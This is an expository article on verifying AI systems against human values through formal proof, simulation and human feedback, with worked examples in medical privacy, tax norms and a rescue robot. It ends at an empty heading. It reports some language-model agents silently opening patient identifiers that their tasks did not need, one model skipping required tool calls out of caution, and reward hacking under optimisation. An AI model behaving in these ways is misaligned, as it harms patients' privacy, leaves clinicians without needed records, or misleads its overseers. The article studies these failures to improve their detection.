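# Checking AI systems against human values with formal proof, simulation and human feedback

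## What it means to check a system against values

Value alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence (AI) systems to act in line with human values such as privacy, fairness or honesty. It involves both building such a system and checking whether the finished system respects those values. Researchers have proposed three kinds of tool for checking. A mathematical proof can establish that a system follows a rule in every case the proof covers. In simulation, researchers place the system in artificial situations and record what it does. Human feedback consists of people's judgements of its behaviour.

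In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) compare AI systems with surgeons, drivers and dangerous tools, all of which need a licence or certificate, and ask what could serve the same purpose for a system with no human directly in control. The answer depends partly on who is asking. Developers want to find the remaining faults in a prototype. Users want a system that follows ethical norms they accept, and regulators and insurers need to know who is liable when something goes wrong.

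Proof and simulation come from engineering, where a requirement is often a number, such as how many tonnes a bridge must carry or how many milliseconds a brake has to respond. Values are seldom stated as numbers, which causes many of the difficulties in checking a system against them.

### Basic terms

A system is whatever the check covers, such as a robot, a program, or a language model together with the software around it. Its policy, π, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. Sometimes programmers write the policy as explicit rules that anyone can inspect. In a learned system, the policy is stored in millions or billions of numerical settings, and often the only practical way to study it is to watch what the system does.

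A reward function scores states or actions, and researchers use it to represent what an agent or a person wants. A delivery robot's reward function might give ten points for a delivered parcel and subtract a thousand for a collision.

A value is a standard by which people judge states of the world or actions better or worse. The narrower term "norm" means a rule that permits or forbids an action, or attaches consequences to it. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers and found "values", "goals" and "preferences" used interchangeably. They propose treating values as the most general of the three. People form goals by applying their values to a particular context, and preferences rank the options open to them. The distinction matters for checking because a goal does not reveal the value behind it. An auditor who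 knows only that a hospital aims to shorten its waiting times cannot tell whether it cares about patients or money.

A specification is the precise statement that a system is checked against. It can be a logical formula, but Charisi and colleagues also mention sets of example scenarios and statistical limits on behaviour across many test cases.

Many of the systems that now need checking are language-model agents. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. An agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a patient database or an email account. It receives a task in ordinary language, then calls tools and reads the results until it has finished the task.

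Developers shape the behaviour of many such models by training them on human feedback. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which a system produces some behaviour, people compare pairs of examples and pick the one they prefer, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the system to produce behaviour that the reward model scores highly, and the loop starts again.

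### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish two kinds of checking. Verification is checking that a system meets a stated requirement. Validation is checking that the requirement, and the system built to it, are what people wanted, so a system can pass verification and still fail validation.

*Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a patient privacy rule that doctors must not share a patient's medical records without the patient's consent. A hospital might give a language-model agent a similar rule that no answer may contain a patient's name or other identifier unless the task calls for one. This rule is simple to verify because a program can search every answer for identifiers.

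Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, measured how often a search of a model's answers misses access to private data. They planted unique marker strings in 100 synthetic patient records and ran five language models on nine clinical tasks, for a total of 374,000 trials. For each trial they recorded whether the agent opened the patient's identifiers and whether a marker appeared in the answer. On tasks that needed no identifiers, three of the models still opened them in 1.3% to 6.7% of trials, even under the strictest of four written privacy policies. In 48% to 93% of those cases, depending on the model, no marker appeared in the answer, so an auditor who read only the answers would have missed the access.

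Whether this "silent access" violates privacy is a question for validation. The relevant American health privacy standard exempts treatment and gives staff access according to their role, so Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their test, whether a particular task needed the particular access, is stricter than the law. A hospital could still reasonably adopt it, because most patients would object to a clerk who read their files without needing to, even if the clerk never told anyone.

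Widening the specification to cover the log of tool calls as well as the answers would catch silent access. It would not help in the cases that *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied, where assistants had legitimate access to a user's personal history and wrote routine messages on the user's behalf. In one example, a user with diabetes needs a hotel room for a work trip, and the assistant asks the travel coordinator for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The coordinator can now guess that the user has diabetes, even though the message never mentions it.

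Huang and colleagues had a separate language model read each reply and guess the user's sensitive attribute, such as an illness, a religion or money trouble. To correct for lucky guesses, they subtracted the rate of correct guesses on replies written without the sensitive information. A case counted as a leak if any one of five sampled replies leaked. When instructed to protect privacy, three of the five assistants stated the attribute outright in fewer than 1% of cases. The guesser's top three guesses still included it in 16% to 25% of cases. Since the guesser was a language model, these figures show what a capable reader could infer, and a busy travel coordinator might notice less.

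A third example comes from medical research, where hospitals remove identifying details from records before sharing them. American rules list 18 categories of identifier to remove. But *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) points out that the name of a specialist clinic, a rare diagnosis and a treatment date can together identify a child with cancer even after every standard identifier is gone. The rules include a catch-all for any other unique identifying characteristic, but it is too vague to give a program anything definite to search for.

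These failures all occur because privacy depends on context, which a search for forbidden words doesn't take into account. In the theory of contextual integrity, which *MedPriv-Bench* (2026) takes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, privacy means that information flows in ways that suit the context. For example, a diagnosis may be appropriate to share with the patient's doctor but not with an employer. Whether a sentence violates privacy therefore depends on who reads it, why, and what else they know.

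Tzeng and Dignum define the two checks slightly differently, with verification concerning a system's implementation and validation concerning its outputs. A search of outputs for forbidden identifiers is hard to classify under these definitions. In the engineering usage, which Charisi and colleagues follow, the search is plainly verification, and whether the hospital chose the right rule is a separate question.

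### Three tools and what they return

Tzeng and Dignum name three mechanisms for verifying that a system respects values: formal methods, simulations and human feedback. Each produces a different kind of result, so a "pass" from one does not mean the same thing as a "pass" from another.

Formal verification, the main formal method, starts from a mathematical model of the system, a model of its surroundings and a specification. It returns either a proof that the system meets the specification in every case covered or, often, a counterexample, which is a sequence of events in which the system violates the specification. The most popular form, model checking, automatically searches every state the model can reach. The guarantee is strong but covers only what the models include. A proof that a robot never chooses to hit a person doesn't cover the case where its camera mistakes a person for a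 box. Charisi and colleagues think full proofs are unrealistic for complete, complex systems, though engineers can prove properties of their core parts.

Simulation-based testing estimates how often violations occur. If a tester runs 300 independent cases and finds no violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. This estimate assumes that the test cases resemble the ones the system will meet in use. However, testing can include physical devices and messy interactions that nobody knows how to model mathematically. Charisi and colleagues judge it less exhaustive than proof but able to cover many more scenarios.

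Human feedback is a judgement by particular people about the behaviour they saw. If ten nurses approve of an agent's answers, their approval does not cover silent access, because the answers do not show it. The advantage of human feedback over the other tools is that people can object to something no specification mentions. People who grade answers against a written rule are doing verification, but when they judge by their own standards, their feedback also bears on validation.

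Tzeng and Dignum cite works that fit the three labels only loosely. For formal methods they cite *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021), which defines alignment mathematically but, in its worked example, computes it from 20,000 randomly sampled sequences of events. For simulations they cite *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020), which presents a short exam of carefully chosen questions, with proofs that in some settings only an aligned agent can pass. For human feedback they cite *PARL*, a method for training systems that was tested with a program with access to the true reward function in place of human teachers. The strength of a study's result therefore depends on how the researchers computed the answer, and the study's label is a poor guide to it.

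### False passes and false fails

A check can pass a system that violates the value being tested (a false pass) or fail a system that respects it (a false fail). False passes usually worry people more because they lead to a harmful system being certified and used. But rejecting good systems also causes harm, and people soon learn to ignore a check that does so.

A check on single actions can make the same two errors. Lee and colleagues tested a gate that reviews each request to open patient identifiers before it goes through. When one language model reviewed its own requests, it let through 0.9% of the unnecessary ones and blocked 1.3% of the necessary ones. With a different model as reviewer, the figures fell to zero and 0.6%. These are best-case results, because the researchers gave the reviewers the same criterion of necessity they had used to label the tasks.

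False passes have two causes, which call for different remedies. Sometimes the specification is right but the check misjudges whether the system meets it, because the sample missed the bad cases or the mathematical model left out a faulty sensor. More tests or a better model will help. In other cases the check is accurate but the specification leaves out part of the value. For example, a search of answers for patient identifiers would pass a system that improperly accesses patient records but keeps identifiers out of its answers, no matter how many trials were run.

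Published error rates generally cover only the first of these causes. Brown and colleagues, for instance, limit how often a misaligned agent may pass their exam and how often an aligned one may fail, but they define "aligned" by a human reward function that they assume is correct. If that function misdescribes what the person values, an agent can pass an exam with an error rate of zero and still do the wrong thing.

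### Why values are hard to specify

Verification needs a detailed, concrete specification. Tzeng and Dignum argue that this is hard to write for values because values are interdependent, so serving one affects another, and because they are sensitive to context.

The medical agents show how values can be interdependent. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Lee and colleagues tested, never opened patient identifiers unnecessarily. But under the second-strictest policy, it also skipped 15.4% of the calls that other tasks required. It would score perfectly against a specification that covered only privacy, even though the skipped calls could leave a doctor waiting for the right patient's record.

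Tzeng and Dignum illustrate the role of context with a factory that pollutes a region but also brings it jobs. One person defends the factory as good for the community and another opposes it as bad for the community, so both appeal to the same value. A written rule has to settle such cases in advance by listing its exceptions and ranking the values that may conflict. The rule about medical records would need clauses for unconscious patients in emergency rooms, parents of small children and infections that doctors must report by law, among other exceptions.

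The result of a check can also depend on the period it covers. Tzeng and Dignum imagine someone who cares about the environment but drives to work in a storm, then makes up for it by leaving the car at home at the weekend. Checking each trip separately would record a violation, although the person has kept to the value over the week.

Tzeng and Dignum support their argument with examples like these, not measurements. Their argument gives good reason to doubt that anyone will write down privacy or fairness in full, but much less reason to give up on partial specifications. For example, "open no identifiers that the task does not need" is concrete enough to test, and testing it exposed behaviour that a search of the answers had missed.

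McKinlay and colleagues reviewed papers published up to November 2023 and found repeated complaints that people struggle to state their values outside concrete examples. They found no research aimed explicitly at helping people state them better. Developers instead replace the value with something a program can act on, such as a goal, a norm or a measurable feature of the agent's surroundings.

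## Turning a value into a statement that can be checked

All three tools require someone to decide first what counts as respecting a value. A proof needs a formula, a simulation needs a rule for counting violations, and people who judge behaviour need a question to answer. Sierra and colleagues set out a mathematical method for this step. It is simple enough to work through by hand, so it is easy to see where the person specifying the value makes their own choices.

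### A formula for alignment

Sierra and colleagues describe the world as a set of states, a set of actions and a set of transitions. A transition (s, a, s′) means that action a can take the world from state s to state s′. In a payroll system, a state might record how much money each employee has, and paying an employee's salary leads to a state in which that employee has more.

A preference function, Prf, represents a value by giving every pair of states a number between −1 and 1. A positive number means that a particular person, judging by that value, prefers the new state s′ to the old state s. A negative number means they prefer the old state, and zero means they are indifferent. Two people who both care about equality can have different functions for it.

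A norm changes the transitions. Without taxes, paying a salary of 1,000 euros adds 1,000 euros to the employee's account. Under a 20% income tax, the same action leads to a different state, with only 800 euros added. To measure how well a norm fits a value, one follows the sequences of transitions, or paths, that are possible under the norm and averages the preference over all their steps:

alignment = (sum of Prf(s, s′) over every step of every path) / (total number of steps)

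A positive result means that the norm tends to move the world towards states the person prefers.

Most worlds have too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues estimate the average from their 20,000 sampled paths of ten steps each. They treat all transitions as equally likely but acknowledge that real choices are not. This simplification matters when the norm is a tax, because the calculation leaves out the changes people often make to their behaviour in response.

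### Taxing a game

The example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players, here called Ann and Bob, each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 6 points, and if both defect, each gets 3. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other player gets nothing. The state is the pair (x, y), where x is Ann's total so far and y is Bob's.

Sierra and colleagues compare three norms: no tax, a fixed tax of one third on every gain, and an incremental tax that takes nothing from a gain of 3, 3 points from a gain of 6 and 5 points from a gain of 9.

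Their most direct reading of equality measures inequality as the gap between the players divided by the larger total. The preference is the amount by which inequality falls:

Prf(s, s′) = |x − y| / max(x, y) − |x′ − y′| / max(x′, y′)

Suppose both players have 12 points, and Ann defects while Bob cooperates. Without a tax, she gains 9, so the state becomes (21, 12). Inequality rises from zero to 9/21, and the step scores −0.43. With the one-third tax, she gains 6, and the step scores −6/18, or −0.33. With the incremental tax, she gains 4, and the step scores −4/16, or −0.25. Inequality rises under all three norms, but it rises least under the incremental tax.

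If Ann cares only about personal gain, her preference is (x′ − x) / max(x′, x). The same step now scores 0.43 with no tax, 0.33 with the one-third tax and 0.25 with the incremental tax, which reverses the ranking of the norms.

Sierra and colleagues present both formulas as ways in which someone might interpret "equality", and add two that mix equality with gain. One multiplies Ann's relative gain by how equal the players end up. The other takes half of Ann's relative gain and subtracts half of Bob's. Worked out for the same step, the four readings give these scores:

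| Ann's reading of "equality" | No tax | One-third tax | Incremental tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality alone | −0.43 | −0.33 | −0.25 |
| Own gain multiplied by equality | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Own gain minus Bob's gain | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Personal gain alone | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

If Bob gains instead of Ann, her scores for equality alone stay the same, because that formula doesn't depend on who is ahead. Her scores for "own gain minus Bob's gain" turn negative, so she prefers the incremental tax. The other two readings give zero under every norm.

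In the sampled ten-round games, the results also depended on how the players chose their moves. Sierra and colleagues tried four set-ups in which one player always made the same move and the other chose at random. Under equality alone, the incremental tax came first in all four. Under each mixed reading, the three norms tied, except that the incremental tax came first when Bob always defected. Under personal gain, having no tax came first outright only when Ann always cooperated. When both players chose at random, the norms tied under every reading.

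When equality was the only value considered, no tax and the one-third tax always tied. If play starts from zero, a fixed tax shrinks both totals in the same proportion and leaves their ratio unchanged. The two options did not tie in the single step above because the 12 points each player already had were not taxed. Personal gain is also a ratio, so by the same reasoning they should tie there too, but the reported results differ between them in at least two set-ups. The formula alone does not explain this difference, though a different starting point or chance in the sampling might.

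### Measuring change or measuring level

The equality formula subtracts the new inequality from the old at each step, so the intermediate terms cancel over a whole path and the result depends only on the first and last states. Suppose Ann always cooperates and Bob cooperates in exactly half of ten rounds. Without a tax, they finish on 30 and 75 points, an inequality of 0.6, and the average per step is −0.060. Under the incremental tax, they finish on 15 and 35, and the average is −0.057, which is only slightly better. Because the intermediate terms cancel, a game in which Bob held a large lead for nine rounds and lost it in the tenth would score as well as one in which the players stayed level throughout.

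*Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2020) instead scores how equal the players are after each step, using the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. The preference is 1 − 2|x′ − y′| / (x′ + y′), which gives 1 for perfect equality and −1 when one player has everything. Ann's step from (12, 12) now scores 0.45 with no tax, 0.60 with the one-third tax and 0.71 with the incremental tax. The ranking is the same as under the original equality formula, but the scores are now positive. An auditor who set the pass mark at zero would therefore fail all three norms under the original formula and pass all three under this one.

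In *Measuring Value Alignment*, Barez and Torr (2023) apply the change-based approach to a self-driving car with three states: safe, unsafe and accident. A car that always drives slowly and stays safe scores zero for safety, because its state never gets better or worse. A car that drives fast when conditions are safe scores about −0.22. This ranking is sensible, but a car that started in the accident state and stayed there would also score zero. Such scores can therefore compare norms from the same starting point, but cannot show that a system is safe enough.

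### Rules or scores

A specifier can also write the value as a rule that behaviour either follows or breaks. A rule suits a proof, which needs a yes-or-no statement, but someone still has to decide how it applies. The hospital rule that no answer may contain an identifier "unless the task calls for one" leaves open which tasks those are. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that principles normally need this kind of interpretation. He cites findings that in a substantial share of the comparisons used to train models, the written principles either conflict or favour neither answer. The choice then depends on how the person or program labelling the comparison interprets the principles.

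In *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, Caputo (2024) describes how judges make general rules more specific by applying them to one case after another, and proposes using AI to generate cases for the same purpose. People can agree on how to settle a case while disagreeing about the values behind it. Each settled case can also serve as a test of an AI system.

Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, use a branching diagram to link abstract values to properties that a program can measure. In their example, "fairness" is at the top, more specific ideas of fairness are below it, and the measurable properties are at the bottom. They developed the example with users of uHelp, an app for asking people in one's social network for everyday help. A community of single mothers took fairness to mean that members should give help as well as ask for it. A community supporting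 older people rejected this definition because the older members mostly ask for help and rarely volunteer. This community took fairness to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. A program that applied the single mothers' rule to the other community would report many violations that nobody there objected to.

Osman and d'Inverno then multiply how far a community satisfies each property by the property's importance, and average the results. In their example, a property with importance 1 is half satisfied and one with importance 0.5 is 90% satisfied, so the score is (0.5 + 0.45) / 2, or 0.475. Because they divide by the number of properties rather than by their total importance, a community that satisfied both properties completely would score only 0.75, and a reader who assumed the highest possible score was 1 would judge it too harshly.

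### Values in conflict

In *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (2023), Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use scores to choose between rules. For each value, they score how praiseworthy it is to perform an action and how praiseworthy it is to skip it, both from −1 to 1. An obligation to perform the action promotes the value by half the difference between the two scores.

In an example from Serramia and colleagues, agents on their way somewhere find garbage blocking the path. For civility, cleaning it up scores 0.8 and skipping the job scores 0, so an obligation to clean it up promotes civility by 0.4. For timeliness, the scores are −0.5 and 0.5, so the obligation promotes timeliness by −0.5. Serramia and colleagues rank civility above timeliness and convert the ranking into weights of 2 and 1. The obligation's total is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5, or 0.3. An obligation to clean up all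 visible garbage totals 0, and permission to kick garbage out of the way totals −1. The method therefore selects the obligation to clean up garbage that is in the way.

The example gives civility twice the weight of timeliness, but that ratio comes only from the ranking, and Serramia and colleagues note that there is no universal way to convert a ranking into weights. If civility weighs only 1.1 times as much as timeliness, all three rules score below zero and it is best to have no rule. If it weighs six times as much, the obligation to clean up all visible garbage wins by 2.0 to 1.9. Civility ranks first in every case, so asking people which value matters more is not enough to choose the rule.

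One way to avoid weights is to keep the scores separate. Montes and Sierra use Pareto optimality, a concept from economics. A combination of strategies qualifies if no other combination would improve one player's alignment without reducing another's. This rules out wasteful outcomes but usually leaves many others, and someone still has to choose among them. According to Tzeng and Dignum, researchers have no agreed method for resolving conflicts between values, especially when the values are hard to measure on a common scale.

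### One person's values or a group's

Serramia and colleagues also tried their method on answers to the 2017 European Values Study, a large survey. They weighted religion by the share of respondents who called it important and gave the remaining weight to permissiveness. They then used the answers of religious and non-religious respondents to score two actions, adoption by same-sex couples and justified divorce. Permitting such adoptions scored 0.56 for Sweden and −0.62 for Albania, so the method recommended permitting them in Sweden and prohibiting them in Albania. The recommendations for divorce were the same.

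The results depend heavily on the details of the specification. Religious Swedes scored adoption at 0.44 and non-religious Albanians at −0.58, so how someone ranks religion against permissiveness is not enough to infer their view of adoption by same-sex couples. The survey question was about whether same-sex couples are as good parents as other couples, which is different from whether the law should let them adopt. Many people also believe that some rights should hold whatever a majority thinks. The method can accommodate such rights only through the list of candidate norms, from which a specifier could omit the prohibition.

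Combining people's preferences also raises a mathematical difficulty. Suppose three people rank privacy policies A, B and C. The first person's order is A, B, C, the second's is B, C, A and the third's is C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so they don't give a group ranking that can be written down.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting method fully escapes this kind of trouble. With three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

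- It works for every possible set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options does not depend on how people rank a third.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that circular majorities become almost certain as the pool of raters grows. This cannot hold for every population and set of options. With three options and rankings drawn at random, the chance levels off near 9% however many people vote. Still, a specifier with many raters and many options should expect some circular majorities.

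The problem affects systems trained on human feedback even if nobody thinks of the training as a vote. Halpern (2026) explains in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual methods compress people's preferences into a single score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* reports that the standard reward model ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting method that gives each option points based on its place in each voter's ranking.

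Suppose three people rank three answers A, B, C and two people rank them B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins. Without C, A would have won by three votes to two. Everyone places C directly below B, so C might be just a slightly worse copy of B, yet adding it changed the winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this weakness to near-copies among the flaws that training on feedback inherits from voting. However, another result shows that the training does follow majorities if a single person labels each pair of answers.

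Specifiers can get around Arrow's theorem in several ways, each with a drawback. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes choosing at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery would win a majority against it. Each of the three privacy policies would get a one-third chance. This treats the voters evenly, but a hospital could hardly choose a privacy policy at random for each request.

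Averaging scores, as Sierra and colleagues do, avoids the theorem because scores contain more information than rankings. But it assumes that a 0.4 from Ann means the same as a 0.4 from Bob, which is hard to establish. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) considers related theorems about what is good for a whole population, and suggests that an AI system should remain uncertain about its objective. A check against an uncertain objective will sometimes have to return "undecided".

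### Values that change

Even a specification that suits everyone today can go out of date. For example, Tzeng and Dignum note that growing concern for the environment may lead people to expect systems to put sustainability ahead of other values. Sierra and colleagues' formula uses a fixed preference function, so it applies today's preferences to every step of a path, however far in the future. The function could be made to vary with time, but nobody knows what people will prefer in ten years.

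AI systems may also help change the values by which people judge them. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls this "performative target shift" and suggests that people who deal with AI agents every day may gradually become more willing to let them act on their own. An agent that failed a check on unauthorised actions could then pass a later one without having changed. Dating each specification and keeping the old versions lets an auditor who repeats a check see whether the system or the standard has changed.

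### Is there a stable target?

Großmann argues that alignment is not well defined, because human values do not provide a single, unchanging target. People disagree about what the target should be, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want, and their values change.

Großmann also argues that judging a system by its eventual effects does not avoid the problem. If an AI system in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, its behaviour would have looked aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, a judge looking back could call the system misaligned, although the system had not changed. He concludes that one should assess alignment against a target fixed in advance, but then someone has to choose the target. Even narrow targets involve contested judgements. Researchers who removed gender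 bias from a program's representation of words deleted the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", so they had to decide which associations were stereotypes.

The main reply is that people can agree on a fair way of choosing principles without agreeing on values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argued that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to discover which morality is true. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, develop this idea, arguing that the right target is whatever principles a fair process produces. They argue that simpler targets, such as following the user's intentions or being "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance and do not justify a system's behaviour to the other people it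 affects.

One candidate for such a process is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles for a society without knowing what position they will have in it. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* tested this with principles for governing AI. The researchers report in the magazine Nautilus that participants who did not know their own position were more likely to choose principles that favoured the worst off. This shows that the procedure affects what people choose, but not that people who dislike the outcome would accept the procedure as fair.

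Großmann finds the fair-process view more plausible than the search for one correct set of values, but objects that it only moves the problem to defining a fair process. That may still help, because people who will never agree about assisted dying may well agree that both sides should have a say, and an auditor can check who took part and whether anyone could object. But Arrow's theorem applies if the process includes a vote over three or more options, and the principles the process produces will need interpreting like any others.

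In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) distinguishes three sources of misalignment: the question of whose interests count, objectives that fail to capture what people want, and people's inability to see what the system is doing. A fair process mainly addresses the first. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests that when people reach no agreement, each party can sometimes run its own system for its own goals. This could work for writing assistants, but not for a system that serves all the patients in one hospital.

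Großmann's argument is strong against a single specification for all people and all times, but much weaker against a hospital's privacy rule that states whom it covers, who approved it and when. He himself accepts that people can specify targets for narrow tasks, such as limiting an agent to approved actions.

### How a bad specification shows itself

A specifier can find some faults before testing any system by trying the formula on cases where the right answer is obvious. Under a 100% tax in the tax game, for example, Ann and Bob would stay at (12, 12) whatever they did. A formula that measures only equality would score this norm at zero, better than any of the three norms scored when Ann defected and Bob cooperated. The formula ignores how much the players have, so it gives equal players the same score whether they are rich or poor. The incremental tax already shows this fault to some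 degree, since it reduces the reward for mutual cooperation from 6 points each to 3, the same as for mutual defection.

Simple cases also reveal formulas that do not match their descriptions. Sierra and colleagues describe "own gain minus Bob's gain" as a preference for personal gain only if equality is not lower. Yet the formula gives Ann a score of 0.21 for moving from (12, 12) to (21, 12), which makes the players less equal. In the uHelp example, Osman and d'Inverno want members to ask for help no more often than they offer it, but their formula requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1. If the highest possible ratio is 10, a member who asked ten times and offered twice would score 0.44, while one who asked twice and offered ten times would score −0.8. Proving that a system satisfied this formula would therefore prove that it encouraged the behaviour the single mothers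 wanted to prevent.

Other faults appear only when a system is optimized to score well. LaCroix mentions reward hacking, in which a system scores highly without doing what people wanted, along with harmful side effects and perverse incentives. Großmann cites experiments in which training a model harder against a learned reward first improved its results on a more trusted measure, then worsened them. The specifier therefore needs a measure that played no part in the training, so that falling results on it can serve as a warning when the score is rising.

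Sometimes a system's own actions hide its faults. Großmann describes research on predictive policing, where a program sends officers to the areas with the most recorded crime. Officers record more crime wherever they patrol, so the program sends even more officers to the same areas, and the new records appear to confirm its predictions. Detecting the problem would require crime figures that do not depend on where the police went.

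## Proving that explicit decision rules respect an ethical priority

Some systems choose their actions by following rules that a programmer wrote, such as "protect people first, then the robot, then finish the task". Model checking can establish whether such a program keeps to its ranking in every situation the check covers. For example, researchers proved statements about the decisions of a small robot that tries to stop people from falling into a hole, and they also ran the robot on a real floor.

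### A robot that rescues people

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) starts from physical trials that Winfield ran with other colleagues. A wheeled robot had to reach a target without falling into a hole, while other robots, standing in for humans, drove towards the hole. These "humans" avoided collisions automatically, so the first robot could divert them by getting in their way. When one "human" was in danger, the robot saved it every time. With two in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

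A component called a consequence engine guides the robot's choices by simulating every available action and recording what would happen to the humans and the robot. In one of the paper's example scorings, a safe outcome scores 0, a collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10. The version that Dennis and colleagues checked keeps the actions with the lowest total score for the humans, then narrows those to the ones with the lowest total score for the robot. The robot takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its target.

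Suppose staying on course would let a human fall, while cutting in would cause a collision. Staying on course scores 10 for the human and 0 for the robot, and cutting in scores 4 for each. The engine compares the human's scores first, so the robot cuts in, however badly the collision would damage it.

### Model checking step by step

Model checking starts with a finite set of states, but a real floor has infinitely many positions. Dennis and colleagues therefore replaced the floor with a 5 by 5 grid when they rewrote the robot's program in Java. The hole is in the centre, and the robot and two humans, H1 and H2, start in a column along one side. At each step the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

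A state records the positions of the robot and the two humans, along with the robot's beliefs. There are at most 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 ways to place the three of them, and many never occur because the humans only move towards the hole. At each step, each human either moves or stays put, so a state can lead to up to four others.

Next, someone uses temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic, to write the property to be proved. The symbol □ means "always", so □p means that p is true now and at every later moment. The symbol ◇ means "eventually". For programs that store beliefs, the checker also accepts B, for "believes", so B(r, p) means that the robot r believes p.

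The checker then runs the program. Wherever events could go more than one way, it follows each branch until it has covered every possible execution. If it finds no violation, it has proved the property for that program on that grid. Dennis and colleagues used this method to prove that the robot always reaches its target.

If the checker finds a violation, it returns a counterexample. Dennis and colleagues could not prove that the humans never fall. In one failing case, H2 is about to step into the hole, which lies on the straight path between H2 and the robot.

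A counterexample can mean that the program is wrong, that the model is wrong or that the property asks too much. Here the researchers changed the property, since the robot can't save someone it can't reach. They gave the robot two more perceptions, that a human is in danger and that a safe path to that human exists, and proved this for H1:

□( B(r, H1 in danger) ∧ B(r, safe path to H1) → □¬B(r, H1 in the hole) )

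In words, whenever the robot believes that H1 is in danger and within reach, it will never afterwards believe that H1 has fallen. The same property was proved for H2.

The formula printed in the paper closes the first bracket before the arrow. By the usual rules, it would then apply only to runs in which H1 is in danger and reachable at every moment, so one moment of safety would satisfy it. The explanation in words makes clear that the formula is meant to express the stronger property.

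### Why the second human still falls

Dennis and colleagues also exported the program's states to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. In this analysis, H1 never falls into the hole and H2 falls with probability 0.71875.

This is consistent with the proof, because the proved property only applies when a safe path exists. On its first move, the robot always goes to a far corner, the safe square closest to its target. A human has to move at least once before the robot can tell they are in danger. Whenever both humans were in danger at once, the hole lay between the robot and H2. The property does not apply in that case, so H2's fall does not violate it.

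The robot is partly responsible for H2 being out of reach. Its engine predicts the results of only one action at a time, so it cannot predict that a harmless move to the corner may leave the robot unable to help later. A stricter specification could forbid the robot from moving anywhere the hole might cut it off from a human, and this program would not satisfy that specification. Dennis and colleagues note that the result would also have been different if the robot had chosen at random between equally good first moves.

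The value 0.71875 is exact for the grid but does not predict the physical robot's results. On the grid, the robot can cross the whole floor in one step, and the humans sometimes stand still. In the trials, the humans moved steadily towards the hole, and small differences in when they started determined which of them the robot could reach.

### Proving what an agent believes

The property for H1 covers only what the robot believes, not whether H1 actually falls. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) explain why they write properties this way in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. Proving □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens, requires a model of the physical world, which contains many assumptions that are hard for users to find. They propose instead proving □B¬bad, that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening.

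The checker is given a list of every perception the agent can receive and tries all combinations, so the proof doesn't rely on guesses about how the world will behave. It covers the agent's decisions for any sensor input. This suits a regulator who wants to know whether an automatic pilot would make the same choices as a human pilot with the same information.

The disadvantage is that an agent can satisfy the property by being wrong about the world, so someone has to test its sensors separately.

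### Checking the decision rule alone

Dennis and colleagues also checked the rescue robot's consequence engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions and four possible outcomes: the human falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, the human has a collision, and the robot has a collision. Any action could have any set of these outcomes, which gives 16 possible sets for each action and 16⁴, or 65,536, combinations for all four actions.

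In all of them, the checker proved that the engine selects an action that would put the human in the hole only if every other action would too. It also proved that the engine selects an action that would put the robot in the hole only if each alternative would do the same, put the human in the hole or cause the human to have a collision. The engine therefore puts the human's safety first, and this no longer depends on a favourable grid layout.

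The check leaves out cases with several people, because it considers only whether an action has an outcome, not how many people are affected. When several humans are involved, the engine adds up their scores. If a collision scores 4 and a fall scores 10, three collisions total 12, so the engine would let one person fall to spare three others a collision. Few people would endorse that choice, and the isolated check would not reveal it.

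### Choosing the least bad plan

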